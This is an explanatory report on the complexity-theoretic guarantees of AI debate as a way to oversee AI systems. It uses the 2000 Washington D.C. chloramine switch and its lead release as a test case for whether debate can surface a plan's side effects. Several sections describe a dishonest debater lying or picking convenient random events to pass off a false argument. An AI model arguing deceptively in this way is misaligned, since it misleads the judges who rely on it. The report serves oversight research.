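# Can the complexity theory of AI debate guarantee that a plan's side effects are found?

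## Debate, judges and the side effects of plans

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot assess unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually a human who knows much less than either of them, and the judge picks the winner. Developers would train both systems to win, hoping that each would then have a reason to expose the other's mistakes and that the judge could reach the truth without doing the underlying work. Researchers have studied the method mathematically, mostly by adapting complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs. They have proved that, under stated assumptions, a weak judge can use debate to settle questions far too hard to settle alone.

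Debate is an obvious way to check plans, because whoever writes a plan says what it is for but seldom lists everything else that will follow from it, and often does not know. Here, a side effect is a consequence of carrying out a plan that the plan's description leaves out and that the judge would object to if told.

### Why a judge needs help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced the method, sorts tasks by how much people can contribute to supervising them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and an AI system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can still judge. For example, a person who could never steer an oddly built robot through a backflip can still see whether it managed one. In harder tasks, a person cannot tell good work from bad even after hearing an explanation,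 because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point the flaw out, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

More recent work starts from tasks that AI systems already attempt. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The project involves many defensible choices, and its loose instructions leave out some requirements, such as not computing hundreds of statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to assess the finished product directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and paying experts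 to read every draft would be too expensive.

### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and declares a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The papers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob, or the two provers. In this report, the Proposer proposes and defends a plan or claim, the Critic attacks it, and the Judge is the weak but trusted party who decides the winner.

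Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A Judge who stopped the debate after the objection would have missed this and chosen wrongly. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the Judge can decide, without listing everything relevant to the choice. The method relies on strong opponents to pick the line that matters.

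All this depends on the paper's central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

A debater brought up the passport, which neither the question nor the answer had mentioned. Irving and colleagues expect something similar with dangerous proposals. They write that if one debater constructs a long answer that would have bad consequences, the other can warn the Judge of the risk while most of the answer stays hidden. They add that this holds only if the paper's safety claims are true.

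### The chloramine switch in Washington, D.C.

A real plan makes it possible to test that expectation. It involved no AI, and its consequences are by now well documented.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers operates the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the capital's drinking water. A separate utility, the D.C. Water and Sewer Authority (now DC Water), pipes it to homes. Waterworks leave some disinfectant in the water to keep bacteria from growing on the way to the tap. The Aqueduct used free chlorine, which reacts with natural material in the water to form by-products that may raise the risk of cancer. Federal limits on these by-products were about to tighten, so on 1 November 2000 the Aqueduct switched to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer of them.

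The plan did what it was for. By-products fell by an estimated 47 percent on average, according to EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*, a notice from the federal Environmental Protection Agency. But the switch also released lead from old pipes, which DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* describes as an "unintended consequence". The fullest official inquiry, EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), supplies the causal chain:

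1. Many homes drew their water through lead. A 2003 inventory estimated that 23,071 of about 120,000 service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the main in the street, were lead.
2. From the mid-1990s the Aqueduct kept free chlorine high, at roughly 2.2 to 3.2 milligrams per litre, to control bacteria.
3. Free chlorine is a strong oxidant. It turned the mineral crust inside the lead pipes into lead dioxide, a form of lead that chemists label Pb(IV) and that barely dissolves in water. While this crust lasted, little lead reached the tap.
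4. In November 2000 chloramine, a weaker oxidant, took the place of free chlorine. The water's oxidation-reduction potential, a measure of how strongly it oxidises what it touches, fell.
5. At the lower potential the crust shifted from Pb(IV) to Pb(II) compounds, which dissolve more readily, especially in water of low pH. The pH of the District's water varied with the seasons, and in 2001 and 2002 its average fell at times to about 7.0.
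6. Lead dissolved into the water standing in the pipes, and residents drank it.

Federal rules require a utility to act when more than a tenth of the homes it samples exceed 15 micrograms of lead per litre. The rule therefore depends on the 90th percentile, the level that nine in ten sampled homes do not exceed. It was 12 micrograms per litre in the summer of 1999. EPA reports 36 for the year ending June 2001 and 75 for the following year. It stayed at 40 or more until the end of 2004.

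Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Records establish the chlorine doses and the date of the switch. EPA's *Summary of Research Relevant to the D.C. Lead Issue* reports physical evidence for the crust. Researchers scraped the inside of pipes from the D.C. system, examined the scrapings with X-rays and found mostly lead dioxide. The change in the crust is less certain, because chemists' knowledge of lead dioxide's solubility comes largely from models. A rival explanation is that regulators had allowed a lower minimum pH from July 2000, four months before the switch. EPA therefore blames a combination of factors and describes most of them as "likely".

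The best evidence that the disinfectant mattered came from the Aqueduct's routine return to free chlorine for some weeks each year. During the switch in April and May 2004, the utility took detailed samples at seven homes with full or partial lead service lines. At some, lead fell to as little as a tenth of its level under chloramine. EPA warned at the time against drawing firm conclusions from so few homes. In a later inquiry with more samples, it attributed an average of 157 micrograms of lead to the service line under free chlorine and 470 under chloramine.

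The authorities kept using chloramine. A return to chlorine would have meant more by-products, and so might have replaced one health problem with another. From 23 August 2004, according to EPA, the whole system received orthophosphate, an additive that coats the inside of pipes. Lead levels then fell.

### The terms the theorems use

Most of the formal definitions below come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

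A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the switch release lead from the District's pipes?" Formally, it is a set *L* of strings, where a string *x* is in *L* exactly when the answer to the question *x* encodes is yes. A *search problem* is a request for an object, as in "Name a harm that the switch will cause."

The *Oracle* formally represents human judgement. It is a function that takes a short string of bits and returns a single bit, as when an expert looks at one X-ray pattern and says whether it shows lead dioxide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let it represent outside feedback, such as a sensor reading. The Oracle is a black box, so the debaters and the Judge can use its answers but cannot inspect how it reaches them.

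A *witness* is a piece of evidence that makes a "yes" checkable. Suppose *M* is a checking procedure that may consult the Oracle *O*. Then *x* belongs to *L* if and only if there is some witness *w*, of polynomial length, for which *M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*, *w*) = 1. Polynomial means that the length of the witness, and the time it takes to check, grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The six steps above are a witness for the lead question. A Judge who could never have worked them out can still check each one against the record or in the laboratory.

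A debate theorem guarantees both *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that if the answer is yes, an honest Proposer wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the Critic does. Soundness means that if the answer is no, an honest Critic keeps the Proposer's chance of winning to at most *s*, whatever the Proposer does. By definition, *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. So a Proposer should usually win if it says the switch will release lead in D.C., and usually lose if it says the same of a town with no lead in its plumbing. If the gap between *c* and *s* is narrow, the organisers can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

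An *honest debater* follows the strategy the rules prescribe for defending the truth. An honest Critic disputes the step it believes to be false, even if a layman would find a true step more doubtful. A *computationally bounded* debater has only polynomial time. It may be able to trace one suspected reaction through the pipes, but not every possible reaction of every substance in the water. The original theory put no bound on the debaters' computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest debater that can win in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

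These definitions all start from a question *x* that is given to the debaters and the Judge. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply their theory to plans, they treat the plan as the witness, and the argument for it has to show that carrying out the plan "will have the desired outcome". The chloramine plan would have passed that test, since by-products did fall.

### Checking, finding and certifying

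Someone worried about the side effects of the switch could have made three requests, which differ in what the Judge is given at the start. Here *P* is the plan, *h* is a harm, and *w* is an account of how the plan leads to the harm. *M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*P*, *h*, *w*) = 1 means that the account passes checking.

Checking means determining whether some account *w* passes, given *P* and a named harm *h*. The debate is about a harm claim, such as "the switch will release lead", and the debater who defends it is its Proposer, even if that debater entered as Critic of the plan. Washington was in this position by early 2004, when everyone knew to look for lead and investigators could sample taps and dig up pipes.

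Checking can still be slow and contentious. In 2004, a preliminary report from CDC, the federal public health agency, concluded that the water might have contributed to a small increase in residents' blood lead. Five years later, environmental engineer Marc Edwards and his co-authors reported a much more serious effect. They found that the share of young children with elevated blood lead rose from 0.5 percent to almost 5 percent in the second half of 2001, according to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. CDC's *Important update* (2010) then disclosed that many test results from 2003 had been unavailable for its 2004 analysis. A finding in one city also doesn't settle the question for others. EPA notes that switching to chloramine does not necessarily raise lead everywhere, since some pipes never formed a lead dioxide crust that could be lost. WashU's *Keeping lead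 out of drinking water when switching disinfectants* (2020) reports that many cities have nonetheless put off switching because they fear a lead crisis.

Someone trying to find a side effect starts with only *P* and has to produce both *h* and *w*. The Aqueduct was in this position in October 2000. Thomas Jacobus, its general manager, later told The Washington Times (2004) that if chloramine had caused the lead problems, "we didn't know it at the time". The standard theory would not have helped him much, because the federal lead rule assumed that pipes carry Pb(II) crusts, and under that assumption step 3 of the chain does not arise. A study that identified lead dioxide films in Cincinnati's pipes appeared in 2001, after the switch. But a possible remedy was already known, because consultants had recommended a dose of phosphoric acid in 1998 in case the Aqueduct decided to use a corrosion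 inhibitor. Nobody can be sure how well it would have worked on pipes coated with lead dioxide, but someone who had thought of the harm could have tested it.

Knowing about one such harm only partly helps a Critic find the next. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) describes lead contamination in two North Carolina cities, which investigators traced to a different chemical used to clear cloudy water, and a case in Maine that followed the installation of an arsenic-removal system. A Critic who had learned from Washington to suspect new disinfectants could have missed both.

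Certifying also starts from *P* alone, but it has to show that *no* pair of *h* and *w* passes. The debate is about the no-harm claim, that the plan has no harmful side effect at all. One good account of the lead problem refutes this claim, but neither the failure to find such an account nor a reassuring measurement proves it. For the year to June 2001, the utility reported a 90th-percentile lead level of 8 micrograms per litre, well within the limit. In 2004, EPA recalculated the figure with samples that the utility had left out and got 36. EPA could do this because the water had been tested for lead; if nobody measures a harm, there is no figure to recalculate. And once the authorities added orthophosphate, they had, strictly speaking, a new plan, and someone could ask again whether it did any harm.

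The debater who raised the passport problem was the one who found it, and the hope for AI debate is that a capable Critic would have found the problem with lead in the same way. The theorems may guarantee less than that. Do they cover only checking, or also finding, or even certifying?

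## What the theorems guarantee once the question is fixed

The theorems about debate are strongest when somebody has already asked the question. If two debaters disagree about whether the switch to chloramine will release lead, the theorems limit how long the honest debater and the Judge each need to compute, and how many questions people need to answer.

### Turns in a debate as "there is" and "for all"

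Irving and colleagues proved the earliest of these theorems. They replaced the human Judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, and they put no limit on the debaters' computation. Under these conditions, debate can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory polynomial in the length of the question, with no limit on time. Without debaters, *H* can decide only the questions in P, which a computer can settle in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, although nobody has proved it.

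The game of Go shows how a question can become a debate. If Black can force a win, then there is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is another move for Black, and so on until Black has the higher score. Two debaters who disagree about this can simply play the game, and a Judge who plays badly can still check the rules and count the points. Every question *q* in PSPACE has an equivalent of the same form:

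∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

Here ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for all". The Proposer, who says that the answer is yes, chooses the value for each ∃, and the Critic chooses the value for each ∀. If the statement is true, the Proposer can win whatever the Critic does, and if it is false, the Critic can win whatever the Proposer does.

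Longer debates can decide harder questions. In a debate of one turn, the Proposer supplies a witness and *H* checks it. Two turns are enough for a statement such as "there is an account of how the switch will release lead that withstands every objection". With any fixed number of turns, debate reaches some level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between P and PSPACE. The number of turns has to grow with the length of the question for debate to reach PSPACE, but polynomial growth is enough. Debate cannot decide questions beyond PSPACE under these rules, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out who wins by playing out every possible debate one after another, reusing the same memory.

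Counting primes is one of the paper's examples, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose the Proposer claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It has to split its total between the two halves of the range, and it claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is right, so the Critic challenges the three. The Proposer then claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and the Critic challenges the two. Next the Proposer claims one prime among 8 and 9 and one among 10 and 11, and the Critic challenges the claim about 8 and 9. The Proposer must now say that either 8 or 9 is prime, which the Judge can refute unaided. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and twenty are enough for about a million.

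The Judge does very little here, but the Critic has to count the primes itself to know which half of the range contains the false figure. If the range runs up to numbers of 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which no computer could carry out. They call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

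They also point out that debaters can use the same halving method to check a simulation of a plan's effects, but only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could choose random events that make each step look plausible even though the overall outcome is extremely improbable.

### Honest debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to deal with both problems. Their definition of a debate protocol specifies the honest debaters' running time, the Judge's running time, and the number of questions the Judge asks the Oracle. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the Judge needs much less. Ideally, the number of Oracle queries does not grow with the size of the problem.

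Only the Judge's queries to the Oracle count towards the third cost, because a person has to answer them. The debaters consult the Oracle too, but in practice an AI system would do this by predicting a person's answer from what it learned in training. After training, the debate still takes place, but nobody supplies human judgements, and users trust the Proposer's output unless the Critic points out a flaw.

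The theorems concern a procedure *M* that would settle the question if someone carried it out in full without mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes *M* as a natural-language plan or set of instructions. This is a plan for answering the question, such as "check every link in the causal chain", and is separate from the plan to switch disinfectants, which the question is about.

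Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three theorems for the case where everyone has *M* from the start. In the table, *T* is the number of steps *M* takes, *S* is the memory it uses, *l* is the length of one Oracle query, and *K* is a measure of sensitivity, explained below. O(*T* log *T*) means a quantity grows no faster than some constant multiple of *T* log *T*, and O(1) means it stays below a fixed limit.

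| Theorem | Conditions | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Judge's Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Oracle always gives the same answer | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3 | The same, with cross-examination | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 6.2 | Oracle's answers vary; cross-examination; *M* is *K*-Lipschitz | O(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*) | O(*K*<sup>2</sup> + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*<sup>2</sup>) |

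Theorem 5.1 uses the halving method. The Proposer states what the memory of *M* would contain halfway through, the Critic says which half of the computation is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left. The Judge has to read a full snapshot of the memory in each round, so its running time depends on *S*.

Cross-examination removes this burden. It lets the Judge read selected parts of a debate instead of the whole, and lets all parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. With a language model, this can be as simple as asking the same model again after deleting the earlier messages. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2020. The protocol for Theorem 5.3 is short:

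1. The Proposer carries out *M* and writes down the result of every step.
2. The Critic names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier results on which that step relies.
3. The Judge reads those results and redoes that one step, asking the Oracle if the step calls for human judgement. The Proposer wins if the step is right, and the Critic wins if it is wrong.

The proof has two cases. If the true answer is yes, the Proposer can win by writing a correct record, whichever step the Critic names. If the true answer is no, any record that ends in yes must contain a mistake, because a correct record would end in no. The Critic can find a mistake by carrying out *M* itself and comparing its record with the Proposer's. The first entry in the Proposer's record that differs doesn't follow from the entries before it, so the Critic wins by naming that entry.

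If the procedure has a million steps, the Judge checks one. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time to prepare its lies, which formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the Critic finds the mistake by redoing all the work, so *M* has to be short enough for both debaters to carry out.

### When the Oracle's answers vary

Two experts may disagree about the same study, and one expert may answer differently on another day, so a fixed function can't represent human answers. In Theorem 6.2, the Oracle instead answers yes to each question with some probability, independently each time it is asked.

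Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes instructions for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies. The instructions are to search the literature, leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, then run certain statistical tests. These instructions are *M*, and whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the Oracle.

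The Proposer carries out the instructions. When it leaves out a study, it has to state the probability that a person would call the study flawed. If it states three quarters and the Critic objects, the Judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed. The Proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

If the Critic does not object, the debate needs a definite answer before it can continue, so the debaters generate one at random using the probability that the Proposer stated. Separate copies of the debaters supply two random numbers between 0 and 1. The protocol adds them, drops any whole part, and uses the result to decide whether the study counts as flawed. Neither side can control the result if the other chooses its number at random. This prevents a dishonest debater from picking convenient random events, a trick that worried Irving and colleagues.

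A weakness remains, because the Judge cannot detect a very small misstatement of a probability. If the Proposer is wrong by about 1/*T* at each of *T* steps, the errors can add up to a different verdict. The *K*-Lipschitz condition limits how much this can happen. It requires that, for any other Oracle *O′* and any question *x*,

|Pr[*M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − Pr[*M*<sup>*O′*</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · max<sub>*z*</sub> |Pr[*O*(*z*) = 1] − Pr[*O′*(*z*) = 1]|

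If *O′* differs from *O* by at most one percentage point on every question *z*, then using *O′* in place of *O* changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K* percentage points. In the caffeine example, *K* would be small if dozens of sound trials clearly supported the same conclusion, because slightly different judgments about flaws would rarely change it. *K* would be large if the conclusion depended on getting every one of those judgments right.

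The Judge's queries grow with the square of *K*. Since *K* can be as large as *T*, the theorem saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. The most useful case is a *K* that stays constant however long the procedure gets, but a constant number of queries can still be very large. With the figures in the published protocol, a *K* of 1 requires about 20 million answers from the Oracle to settle one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, and the version of the theorem verified with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, uses different ones. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows, so it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how many a particular debate would need.

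The guarantee is also weaker than in the other two theorems, where the honest side always wins. This theorem guarantees only that an honest Proposer with a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time, and that a Proposer with a false claim wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest Critic.

### Why one debater is not enough

In 1992, the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, with only a tiny chance of convincing it of a wrong one. One AI system might therefore be able to prove its own answers to a person, so a second debater may seem unnecessary.

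The proof of IP = PSPACE does not extend to human judgement because it needs a formula for every step of the computation. It rewrites each logical step as a polynomial, a formula built from addition and multiplication. The polynomial agrees with the original step when the inputs are 0 and 1, but it also has values at other inputs, such as 5 or 17. The verifier picks such inputs at random, and a prover who has lied about the computation will almost certainly give inconsistent answers there. Human judgement is a black box with no known formula, and a chemist cannot answer a question whose bits are 5 and 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult a black box.

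In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved gets access to the same black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, observe that Irving and colleagues' theorem relativises but Shamir's does not. They conclude that adding a second, opposing prover is one way to restore the guarantee. This matters for the whole field because, according to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box.

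Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can relativise for all computations. To see why, suppose a safety verdict depends on a thousand human judgements, and a single unfavourable one would reverse it. A lone prover says that all thousand are favourable. If one is not, a Judge who tests a hundred at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and would have to check all thousand to be certain. A Critic can name the unfavourable judgement, so that the Judge needs to check only that one. Single-prover proofs remain possible in restricted settings, and Chen and colleagues construct some for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong Oracle answers.

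The Critic has to know which of the thousand judgements to name. In the theory it can find out, because both debaters can consult the Oracle as often as they need.

### How little the Judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the Judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest total number of bits that the Judge must read from the question and the debate to decide correctly.

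For every problem in PSPACE/poly, this number is O(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because the computer also receives an advice string that depends only on *n*. Conversely, PSPACE/poly contains every problem that a Judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits.

The proof applies cross-examination to the Judge's own work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. One of them then writes out every step of the calculation the Judge would use to reach a verdict, and the other names a single step as wrong. The Judge reads the name of that step, its result and its two inputs. If the whole calculation takes *m* elementary steps, the Judge reads log *m* + 3 bits, with the logarithm in base 2. This can't be improved much, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the Judge must read at least log *n* bits, or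 at least log *n* − 3 if it reads bits at random.

In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that about 20 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million, would be enough for a question of a million bits. The exact number depends on the calculation that the debaters do on the Judge's behalf, and for a calculation of a trillion steps the formula gives 43. That is still very little for the Judge to read, but nearly all of it is the address of the alleged mistake, which one of the debaters supplies.

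Even a few bits can require a lot of human effort. An expert might need a whole day to answer "Is this study flawed?", although the answer is only one bit. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how the number of bits would change if the Judge also had to consult people about their values.

### A debate about lead

The chloramine plan shows what these guarantees would amount to in practice. Imagine a debate in October 2000 on the question "Will the switch to chloramine push lead in the District's tap water above the federal action level?" The plan's Critic has named the harm and says yes. Because it now has a claim to defend, it takes the first part in the protocol and writes out its whole argument, and the plan's Proposer looks for a mistake. The Critic's argument has twelve steps:

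1. Thousands of homes draw their water through lead service lines.
2. Water stands in these lines whenever nobody is using it.
3. A mineral crust covers the inside of the lines.
4. The Aqueduct has kept free chlorine high since the mid-1990s.
5. Free chlorine is a strong oxidant.
6. A strong oxidant can turn a lead crust into lead dioxide.
7. The crust in the District's lines is now mostly lead dioxide.
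8. Lead dioxide barely dissolves, so little lead reaches the tap at present.
9. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so the water's oxidation-reduction potential will fall.
10. At the lower potential, the crust will change into Pb(II) compounds.
11. These compounds dissolve readily at the low pH that the District's water sometimes reaches.
12. Enough lead will dissolve to put more than a tenth of sampled homes above 15 micrograms per litre.

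*M* is the instruction to go through the list and ask the Oracle whether each step holds, given the ones before it. The answer is yes if all twelve hold. (The list is also a witness, and two further theorems in the 2023 paper, 7.1 and 7.2, extend the guarantees to debates in which one side supplies a witness.)

The plan's Proposer disputes step 7, arguing that the crust consists of Pb(II) compounds, as the federal lead rule assumes. The Judge now only has to find out what the crust is made of. A laboratory can examine it, as researchers later did, and the crust is mostly lead dioxide. Step 7 is therefore correct, and the Critic wins. The Judge has not considered the other eleven steps and has needed no chemistry beyond the laboratory's report.

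This verdict depends on the Proposer disputing the right step. Suppose step 7 was true and step 12 was false, because the crust would dissolve too slowly to matter. The Proposer would be right that lead would stay below the limit, but it would lose the debate by disputing step 7. The theorem's guarantee covers only a debater who disputes a false step. In 2000, a more promising step to dispute might have been step 10, which has weaker support.

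If the Judge had to rely on expert opinion instead of a laboratory, Theorem 6.2 would apply but wouldn't help. If experts were certain to confirm each of the twelve steps, the whole list would be certain to pass. If they confirmed each step with a probability of 99 percent, the list would pass about 89 percent of the time. A change of one point in each judgement would change the result by about eleven points, so *K* is about 12. The theorem's bound grows with the square of *K*, which is 144, so the Judge would do better to ask about all twelve steps. The same problem arises with any chain of causes in which every link has to hold.

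### What every theorem takes as given

These theorems differ in their protocols and costs, but they share four assumptions.

All of the theorems need a fixed yes-or-no question. In the debate about lead, the word "lead" was in the question before either debater had written anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that standard techniques extend their results to problems that ask for a longer answer, but these techniques break the problem into a series of yes-or-no questions, and somebody has to specify each of those too.

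Everyone must also agree on how to check an answer. In the 2023 protocols, the debaters and the Judge all have the full instructions for *M*. In more recent work by Li and colleagues, the debaters can divide a claim into subclaims as they go, but everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the answers. This assumption limits what a Critic can dispute. If *M* had only checked that by-products would fall, the record would have had no entry about lead, and the Critic would have had no false step to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire record.

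The Oracle has to be right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe, assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will judge. Theorem 6.2 allows for answers that vary at random, but not for a mistake that everyone makes. In October 2000, a Judge who asked twenty experts about step 7 might well have heard from all of them that lead pipes carry Pb(II) crusts, because that was the standard theory. The plan's Critic would then have lost despite making a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether debate can cope with an Oracle that is wrong about some questions.

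Finally, the honest side must have the means to win. Irving and colleagues gave it unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require much less, but their honest debater can still carry out all of *M* and predict the Oracle's answer at every step. Later work on prover-estimator debate is meant to cover arguments too long for either side to check in full. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two equally able AI systems with proper incentives, at least one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. In the debate about lead, the plan's Critic would have needed to know a great deal. To write step 7 in October 2000, it would have had to work out for itself that the District's pipes carried lead dioxide.

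## What makes a question well posed, and whether "what else will this plan do?" is one

The debate about lead started from a named harm. Anyone who approves a plan has a broader worry about what else it will do. No theorem about debate applies to that worry until someone turns it into the kind of question the theorems cover.

### What has to be fixed before a debate starts

The formal models require a language *L* that fixes the right answer for every input. If the inputs are plans, each plan either belongs to *L* or does not. Nobody has to know which, but the answer has to exist before the debate starts, and nothing the debaters say can change it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a more general model in which an answer can be a number or a text, but it still includes a function that measures how far each possible answer is from the truth.

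When debaters split a claim into subclaims, the models also need a rule for combining the answers to the subclaims. Li and colleagues require that the rule give the right answer to the original claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and that people can easily verify this. The rule may reject a split that is valid but hard to verify, and a debater who offers such a split loses immediately.

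The splitting has to end in leaf questions, which the Oracle can answer in a single query each. "Do these scrapings contain lead dioxide?" is a leaf question. In these models, the right answer to a leaf question is by definition whatever the Oracle answers.

The question about lead comes close to meeting these conditions. Once it includes a date, it has one right answer, and laboratory tests can settle much of what the debaters would dispute.

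### Listing a plan's consequences

Suppose somebody instead asks two debaters to list the consequences of switching to chloramine. To score a list by what it omits, the Judge would need a complete list to compare it with, and there isn't one. The switch put lead into the District's water. It also put lead into one kettle on one morning, gave plumbers extra work and gave chemists a research topic. The number of consequences depends on how finely one describes them, and they have no obvious end in time.

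Asking only for harms shortens the list, but whether something counts as a harm depends on the time horizon and the baseline. Lead passed the federal limit within a year of the switch, whereas any cancers from the by-products might have taken decades to appear, so the switch could count as harmful over a short period and beneficial over a long one. Compared with staying on free chlorine, the switch meant more lead but fewer by-products. If the baseline is instead switching and adding orthophosphate on the same day, it meant more lead and probably no benefit.

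The Judge's view also changes as the Judge learns more. An official who read CDC's preliminary report in 2004 might have called the harm minor then, and grave after reading Edwards's study five years later. *L* can hold only one answer, so whoever defines *L* has to choose which state of knowledge to use.

The combining rule causes more trouble. The plan's Proposer might defend the no-harm claim by splitting it into five areas: bacteria, by-products, taste, aquarium fish, and kidney dialysis, which chloramine can make dangerous. Under the rule, the plan is harmless if it does no serious harm in any of the five. But all five subclaims could be true even if the plan released lead from the pipes. The rule would then turn five right answers into a wrong one, which a valid combining rule must never do. The Proposer is therefore also claiming that no other area matters, and answering the leaf questions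 doesn't check that claim.

The Proposer could repair the split by adding a sixth subclaim, "the plan does no serious harm outside these five areas". The list is then necessarily complete, since every harm falls either inside the five areas or outside them. But the sixth subclaim is the original no-harm claim with five exceptions, and splitting it again produces a smaller remainder with the same problem.

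At some point the Proposer has to ask the Oracle whether anything else matters. Experts would answer, and in October 2000 they might well have said no. Because the Oracle's answer to a leaf question is right by definition, the plan would then count as harmless in the formal model. The theorem would still hold, but it would cover only the side effects that experts could think of.

A stricter rule could reject every list of areas that people cannot verify is complete, but then the Proposer of a harmless plan would also lose.

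Combining evidence can be difficult even within a single area. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents for AI safety research. Much of this research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which people make systematic mistakes. In a forum version of the paper, Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, five reassuring studies of corrosion would provide little more evidence than one if all five assumed that the pipes carried Pb(II) crusts.

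### The same problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, in early work on AI, and called it the *frame problem*. A program that reasons about moving a cup has to infer that the cup is somewhere else, and also that the cup is still blue and the door is still shut. Nobody can write a separate rule for everything an action leaves unchanged, so programmers came to assume by default that a fact stays the same unless there is a rule that the action changes it.

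The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects, such as the tea that moves with the cup. Programmers do not want to list every indirect effect of every action, so they write general causal laws and let the program derive the effects.

Raymond Reiter introduced the *closed-world assumption* in 1978, under which a program treats a statement as false if its database does not imply it. This works well for an airline's timetable because the airline knows all its flights, so a flight missing from the timetable does not exist.

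It works badly for the chloramine plan. Suppose the Aqueduct's engineers had written down everything they believed in October 2000, including the standard rule that lead dissolves from Pb(II) crusts at a rate that depends on the water's chemistry. With no rule linking the disinfectant to the crust, a program reasoning from that list would have concluded that the switch would not change the lead level. Its reasoning would have been valid, but it would have withdrawn the conclusion if someone had added the missing rule.

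Reiter's later solution to the frame problem explicitly assumes that the rules cover every way an action can change a fact. Given complete rules, a program can derive consequences that nobody had thought of. But the logic provides no way to test whether the rules are complete. A rival debater could point out a missing rule, but nothing in this work shows that it would.

### A research project with unstated requirements

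Li and colleagues run into the same gap, though they do not discuss it. The social-science project that motivates their paper has unstated requirements, such as not picking out surprising statistics, but their theorems assume a fixed *L* and an agreed combining rule.

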